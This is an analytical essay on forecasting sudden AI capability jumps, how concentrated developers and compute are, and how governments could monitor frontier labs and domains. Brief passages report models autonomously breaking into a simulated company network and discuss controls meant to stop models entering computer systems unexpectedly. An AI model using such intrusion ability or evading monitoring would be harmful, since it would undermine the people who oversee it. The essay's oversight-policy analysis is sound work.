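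The best-documented forecast for protein structure prediction is Mohammed AlQuraishi's 2018 essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He estimated that the problem might be called solved after two more contests, or four years, if the trend including AlphaFold continued. By "solved" he meant only predicting the overall shape, with an average score of about 85. He saw no real reason to assume the trend would continue without new ideas, because experimenters were not producing new structures any faster. He also suspected that colleagues had gone home too optimistic, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once".

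At the next contest, two years later, DeepMind's median score was 92.4. Shortly before the results came out, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, but he still guessed a median of about 80. He writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he might have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics. His 2018 forecast was a typical error of 4 Å by 2022, and he judged from the second-best group's results that the rest of the field was roughly on course for that. DeepMind did something different and reached 1.6 Å in 2020.

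### How forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent scoring of AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had published forecasts himself, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that interpreting their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

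| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
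| First AI solution to an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The researchers in the last row had all published at leading AI conferences, so they were experts on the method, but their forecast was off by 28 years. Todd gave such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

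Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts therefore fell between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's merged index, the old rate was 6 points a year and the new one is 14, so a forecast of 10 falls another four points behind the new trend each year.

His other mistake was about scale. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is a doubling, even though it looks trivial. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 32 per cent eighteen months later, whereas a forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100, but by then the forecast of steady two-point gains is already far too low.

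### What separated the good forecasts from the bad

The better forecasters mostly extended a trend, while the worse ones relied on a general sense of how hard the problem was. Brundage had argued in 2016 that numerical models beat intuition in technology forecasting. But AlQuraishi also used a trend and still predicted progress that was too slow, as did Todd. In both cases, the most recent and fastest trend would have worked better. Always choosing that trend is risky, though. A forecaster who had done so for Watson's move from a quiz show to cancer treatment would have been far too optimistic.

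The domain experts, Kierulf and AlQuraishi, knew very well what their own fields' methods could not yet do, but they overestimated how much of that a general method would need to have built in. Kierulf thought Go needed more Go-specific methods, and AlQuraishi thought predicting protein structures accurately might require physics. AlQuraishi explains the mistake by distinguishing engineering problems, where competent people know which pieces are needed and can estimate the work, from scientific ones, where nobody knows the route and a solution may take a year or a century. He had considered protein structure a scientific problem, and it turned out to be easier than he expected.

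Some people also knew more. Hassabis had seen AlphaGo's internal results, and today's company leaders see their models months before anyone else. This may be part of why they beat the superforecasters, though they also have an interest in sounding optimistic.

The Go and protein forecasts share the bias of any list of famous jumps, because people who correctly expected slow progress in a domain tend to be forgotten. Todd's set is less biased, since many of its questions were fixed before the answers were known. It also includes a cautious forecast that succeeded. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

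None of these forecasts covers who would make the jump. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know what would happen if a particular company put a certain number of people and chips on a problem. In 2016, Brundage asked for regular forecasts at different levels of effort, data and hardware, which hardly anybody was making then. Specialised AI forecasting systems might now help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the remaining challenges.

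### Signs that a domain is open to a jump

After CASP14, AlQuraishi tried to predict where DeepMind would go next, so that academics could avoid being outcompeted. He noticed four things that attracted the company.

1. Publicity. DeepMind gave its biggest teams to projects that would make a splash, such as Go, the video game StarCraft II and AlphaFold.
2. A clear objective and a metric. Hassabis had made this point himself, and CASP provided a new ranking every two years.
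3. A problem where machine learning is the hard part. Protein structure prediction had become one by the late 2010s.
4. Plentiful data that cover most of the problem.

The cases in the earlier sections suggest two more factors. One is an automatic way to check answers, such as the rules of Go or Lean's kernel, which can partly make up for a shortage of data. The other is low past investment, which is how Paul Christiano explains the jump in Go.

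AI has since advanced in mathematics, but much less, if at all, in robotics outside controlled settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

| Sign | Mathematics, before its 2026 results | Robots in unstructured environments |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Yes | Yes |
| Clear objective and metric | Yes, an exact statement to prove | Not for general usefulness |
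| Machine learning is the hard part | Uncertain | Partly, but hands and sensors matter too |
| Plentiful data | Many papers, far fewer computer-checked proofs | Little, because machines must collect it physically |
| Automatic check | Yes, for proofs written in Lean | Only in simulators, which are imperfect |
| Low past investment | In computing yes, in human effort no | Probably not |

The automatic check separates the two columns most clearly, and AlQuraishi's original four signs would have given a weaker signal for mathematics. But this is an easy test for the list to pass, because the two extra signs come partly from the mathematical results they are supposed to predict. Stanford HAI counts self-driving cars as an exception among robots, with mass deployment and promising early safety records. They fit the list because they have a clearer goal than a household robot and far more recorded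 experience, but they took many years of heavy spending and did not arrive in a jump.

AlQuraishi's own predictions are a fairer test, because he made them in advance. He expected DeepMind to take on complexes of several proteins next, despite about ten times fewer known structures to learn from, and thought interactions with DNA were a likely target too. He thought small molecules would be harder, because they are more varied and drug companies hold much of the data, but he still expected a serious push for commercial reasons. AlphaFold 3 covered all three in 2024, though academic groups led that year's CASP on complexes. His predictions correctly identified the company's next targets but didn't help predict who would lead on them afterwards.

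The signs produce false alarms as well. Google Flu Trends had most of them and still failed.

Publicity probably matters less than it did in 2020. AlQuraishi assumed that a company had to commit a team to each problem, and he expected DeepMind to run out of grand problems and spread its researchers thinly over small ones. But a company can now try a general-purpose model on hundreds of problems, as OpenAI did in mathematics, without first deciding which deserve a team. If a problem is exact and a machine can check the answer, a forecaster should now assume that somebody at a frontier developer will try it, even if the problem isn't famous.

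### How concentrated the developers are

A large share of the most capable models comes from a few companies. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI counts 95 of them for 2025. Companies alone produced 87, companies and universities together 5, and universities alone 1. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, so these four account for about half. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had 4.

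The same report counts 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's web summary counts 59 and 35, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding models to the list. People choose the entries by hand, so the figures cover only a selection of the models developers built.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China.

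The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that train the best models. Oracle is among the five largest owners but not among the 20 organisations in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for their computing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

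Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects these two companies to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. According to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, he expects them to account for half of new capacity by the end of 2027. Because the newest chips do three to five times as much per watt, he reasons, that half will provide more computing power than everything installed before. But other buyers will get the other half of the new chips, so the two companies will reach a majority of the total only if their share of new chips keeps rising.

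### DeepSeek R1 as a test

In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) reported experts' warnings about the expense. Epoch AI calculated that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars if the trend continued. Before 2025, figures like these made it easy to conclude that only the richest companies would stay at the frontier.

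In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 came close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, and share prices swung sharply. According to Quartz's summary of Stanford's report, R1 briefly matched the best American models that February, and the lead has changed several times since.

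A forecaster who had named only the three or four largest developers would have missed this. The forecast of rising costs was sound, as Anthropic's spending shows, but rising costs didn't rule out competitors with less money. A better forecast named a type of model rather than a company. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) recalls that his yearly report had predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, and R1 did. Benaich chose this example from among his past successes, so it is weak evidence of how often he is right.

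DeepSeek was an insider, though, since it already built large language models and its people specialized in them. R1 was also not a decisive jump, because OpenAI had introduced this style of reasoning model with o1 four months earlier, in September 2024. The largest developers were still first, but the narrow forecasts were wrong about how long their lead would last.

RoseTTAFold and Leela Chess Zero had followed DeepMind's protein and chess programs in much the same way. Matching a jump is much easier than making it first, so a forecast needs two lists: one of who will make the jump first, and a longer one of who could match it a year later.

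DeepSeek's more recent results fit this. Its V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent early in the year (cited in 凤凰网, *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%*, 2026).

The gap is larger than it looks if the scores are roughly percentages of correct answers, because DeepSeek's model then made about 14 per cent more mistakes (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests favoured the model on price for a given performance but did not show a clear lead in ability. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap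 may have widened again.

If a general-purpose model can attack a problem directly, as with an open conjecture or a published encryption scheme, the next jump will most likely come from one of the few developers with the most computing power, probably OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Knowing who has the most computing power helps a forecaster much less in domains where specialists hold the useful data or hard-won techniques, such as ECMWF's weather data or Kozakov and Vajda's docking methods.

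## Where monitoring should look

A government that wants early warning of the next jump can watch developers, computing power or domains. Watching developers means following whom they hire, what they publish and, if the government has access, how strong their unreleased models are. Watching computing power means recording who owns the chips and how large each training run is. Watching a domain means following its contests, rating lists and open problems. The table shows what each kind of monitoring would have revealed before three of the jumps described earlier.

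| Jump | Developers | Computing power | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, announced January 2016 | A paper on predicting Go moves, 13 months earlier | No warning from the size of the training run | Two such papers, 13 months earlier, but slow progress in ratings |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | John Jumper's move to DeepMind, three years earlier | No warning | DeepMind's success at CASP13, two years earlier |
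| Attack on HAWK, July 2026 | A strong general model, but no sign of the target | A very large training run, but no sign of the target | No warning, because HAWK had survived two years of review |

Watching developers works best when a company has to assemble a team. In 2014 an observer could have noticed that DeepMind had published on Go and employed the computer-Go specialists David Silver and Aja Huang. But DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui private for three months, so only someone with access to the company could have known how good the program was. This approach would also have missed the poker programs, which came from universities.

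The size of AlphaGo's training run would not have alerted anyone. DeepMind used 50 graphics processors for about 29 days. If each could do 5 trillion operations a second, the total was at most about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. A comparison with other Go programs would have been more useful, since AlphaGo's largest version played on 1,920 CPUs and the commercial program Crazy Stone on 32, but an observer has to know the domain to make that comparison.

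The cryptography results pose the opposite problem. An official who tracked training runs would have known that very powerful models were coming in 2026, but not that one of them would break a signature scheme. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026.

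CASP gave the clearest warning, though Mohammed AlQuraishi, who followed it closely, still underestimated AlphaFold 2. Cryptographers had less evidence, but the HAWK attack, once public, was a warning of the lattice results that followed four months later. Watching domains is also the only one of the three approaches that would reliably detect a small team of insiders.

### What current rules watch

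Most current rules use computing power to decide which developers to watch. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest this with evidence of the model's capabilities, and the European Commission can also designate models itself, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

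Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Because they have to reserve chips long before a large run, they may have to notify it before training starts. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

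California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, and the state must set up a way to report serious safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fines can reach $1 million per violation (Baker Botts, *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*).

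New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also adopted California's definition of a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A well-funded start-up with little revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties, however large its model.

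Both state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House published dates for it, none of which has arrived yet. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place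 and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord also addresses something narrower than capability. The planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could do this job well without learning that a model had become good at breaking encryption.

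### AlphaFold 2 against the thresholds

DeepMind's paper gives AlphaFold 2's hardware and training time but not its training compute. Epoch AI estimates compute in such cases from the chips and the time they ran:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Jumper and colleagues used 64 TPU v3 chips for about eleven days, or 950,400 seconds, and each chip can do at most about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training runs never reach full speed, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption:

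64 × 950,400 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of one AlphaFold 2 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | 33 |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 33 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 33,000 |

The assumption about speed hardly matters. At full speed, the run would have used 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and even all five final models together would have stayed below the lowest threshold.

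AlphaFold 2 would fall outside the current laws even if it had used more compute. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* reports that the EU guidelines count a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, but suggests that the EU's AI Office could interpret "language" to include some biological models. Models with a single narrow use are exempt even above the compute threshold, and the law firm Bird & Bird gives speech transcription as an example in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. On that reading, OpenAI's Whisper, another of the jumps described earlier, would also be exempt.

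These laws are meant to prevent serious harm, so exempting AlphaFold 2 would not have defeated their purpose. But the same exemptions would cover a specialised model that helped someone design a dangerous virus.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to deal with this. It required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Biological models are much smaller than language models, so a single threshold would have missed all of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model over the lower limit, the protein language model xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the limit. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B,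 so an American reporting rule would probably not have reached them.

The word "primarily" also left a gap. Epoch AI notes that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. The main public databases hold some seven billion protein sequences. If these average 300 residues and each residue is one token, they add up to about two trillion tokens, a fifth of what such a model learns from. A developer could therefore have included every protein in those databases without having to report.

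President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity guide to the AI Action Plan* confirms that it no longer applies. The centre's earlier *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed requiring oversight at a lower level of compute for models trained on especially sensitive biological data. This would cover small models that a threshold based on compute alone misses, but not AlphaFold 2, which was trained on public archives.

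### The case for watching frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of the surprises of 2026, and a regulator can monitor a few companies much more easily than every university group. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a general explanation for the two companies' lead. Better chips and algorithms help everybody, but they let the biggest spenders reach levels of performance that nobody has reached before. New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore usually appear first in the biggest spenders' models.

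The companies also know things that outsiders can't learn from published models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from November 2026, says both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The claim comes from employees, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but other evidence suggests it exists. Anthropic's lattice results came from an internal model. OpenAI's model had solved many of the problems in its October release by 21 September, so an inspector at the company would have had about two weeks' notice.

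Rules that depend on a model's release can't provide this. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before its public release. The review is optional, and it doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. Axios reports that staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future models internal.

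### How long a lead lasts

AlphaFold 2 is the obvious objection to watching only the largest general models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they acknowledge that the first AlphaFold needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used that year for GPT-3. They write that similar tools could play an important part in developing biological weapons.

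The other objection is that whatever the leaders can do today, many others will soon be able to do. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions:

compute = h(money spent)

performance = a(compute)

Better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get better performance from the same operations. Together they make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a better model, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead (the performance effect).

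The access effect has been strong. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, while the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. If both rates held for another kind of model, the cost of training it would fall from $100 million to $1 million in about three and a half years.

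Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute threshold. At the same rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ about two and a half years later, and the new model would fall below the thresholds in California and New York. Regulators could lower the thresholds every year, but the rules would then cover more and more harmless models.

Using a model gets cheaper even faster than training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 13-fold a year on average. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in usage. If the cost of such attacks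 falls at the average rate, the same work would cost about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two. This projection is very uncertain because benchmark questions are much shorter tasks than the attack's 60 hours of research.

Some of these abilities spread beyond the companies' control. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. No company can withdraw such a model after people have downloaded it.

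Pilz and colleagues reply that diffusion makes it more important to watch the leaders, because the leaders' models show what everybody will have later. Governments can use the time in between to prepare defences, possibly with the leaders' own models. HAWK's designers, for example, withdrew it before anybody depended on it, so it no longer matters how easy the attack becomes.

This reply is convincing for encryption, where defenders can replace a weak scheme, but less so where attack is easier than defence. Defenders with a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling, because smaller developers catch up once the leaders reach it. The warning also has to be recognisable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the signs were fairly clear in cybersecurity,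 where experts had tracked the milestones for years, but that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe and measure.

Monitoring should therefore focus mostly on frontier developers for problems that a general model can attack directly, such as software and encryption. Biology needs separate monitoring that doesn't depend on a model's size.

### What specialists add

In two recent cases, domain specialists did a good job of working out what a new result meant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the first in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its builders secured it properly and left no deliberate way in, so a model can't succeed by recognising a planted flaw. Both OpenAI models broke in without help in every completed run, and both did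 original security research to do so. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

It takes security experts to build such a network and to tell original research from a known trick. They also urged caution about the result because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

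The second case is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. In November it judged whether Anthropic's lattice attack threatened the standards in use, which a proof checker can't do. Anthropic published its work on 30 November and the group's assessment is dated the same month, so its members had presumably seen the work in advance. Governments depend on this kind of judgement. On 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post, the White House and the six companies repeated the official view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

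Specialists are less reliable about timing, as the Go and protein forecasts showed, so monitors would do better to ask them what a result means than when the next one will come. Assessors also need good AI tools, since Dana Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on unique games impossible to read without AI help. As the laboratories hire more specialists, fewer outside specialists are left to judge the laboratories' work.

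### What a combined record would contain

A monitoring office could keep one file for each domain that matters to it, and record three kinds of event.

The first thing to record is a company's entry into a domain, such as its first paper on a problem or its registration for a contest. For example, the protein file would have listed DeepMind's entry in CASP13 in 2018. Each record should include the computing power and staff involved, compared with what is normal in that domain, because AlphaGo would have stood out by that comparison but did not by absolute size.

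The second is specialist hiring. A record of hires from protein structure prediction would have included Jumper's move a year before DeepMind's first CASP result, and a similar record for number theory would have included Levent Alpöge's move to Anthropic. One hire is weak evidence, because companies employ specialists for many reasons and most of their projects lead to no jump. Several hires from the same small field would be worth following up with a phone call.

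The third category is results on held-out tests, whose answers the developers have not seen. These results separate serious entrants from the rest. IBM's work with cancer doctors would have looked impressive in the first two categories, but it had no results showing that patients did better. Google Flu Trends would have failed as soon as somebody compared its new estimates with the official figures. The tests have to belong to somebody other than the developers, as they do in CASP. FrontierMath was a weaker check on OpenAI's models because OpenAI had privileged access to the benchmark's data.

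Held-out tests matter even more for general models, because a developer can try one on a problem without hiring anybody or announcing that it has entered a field. Nothing in the first two categories would have pointed to HAWK. An evaluator could instead have given each new model a set of encryption schemes with weaknesses that cryptographers had found but not yet published, and recorded how many it broke. Such tests would be useful as a warning only if they included the companies' internal models, which no current American rule requires.

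The office should also record failed attempts. After ten years it would know how many entrants had tried each problem and how many had succeeded. Nobody has these figures for any of the domains in this history.
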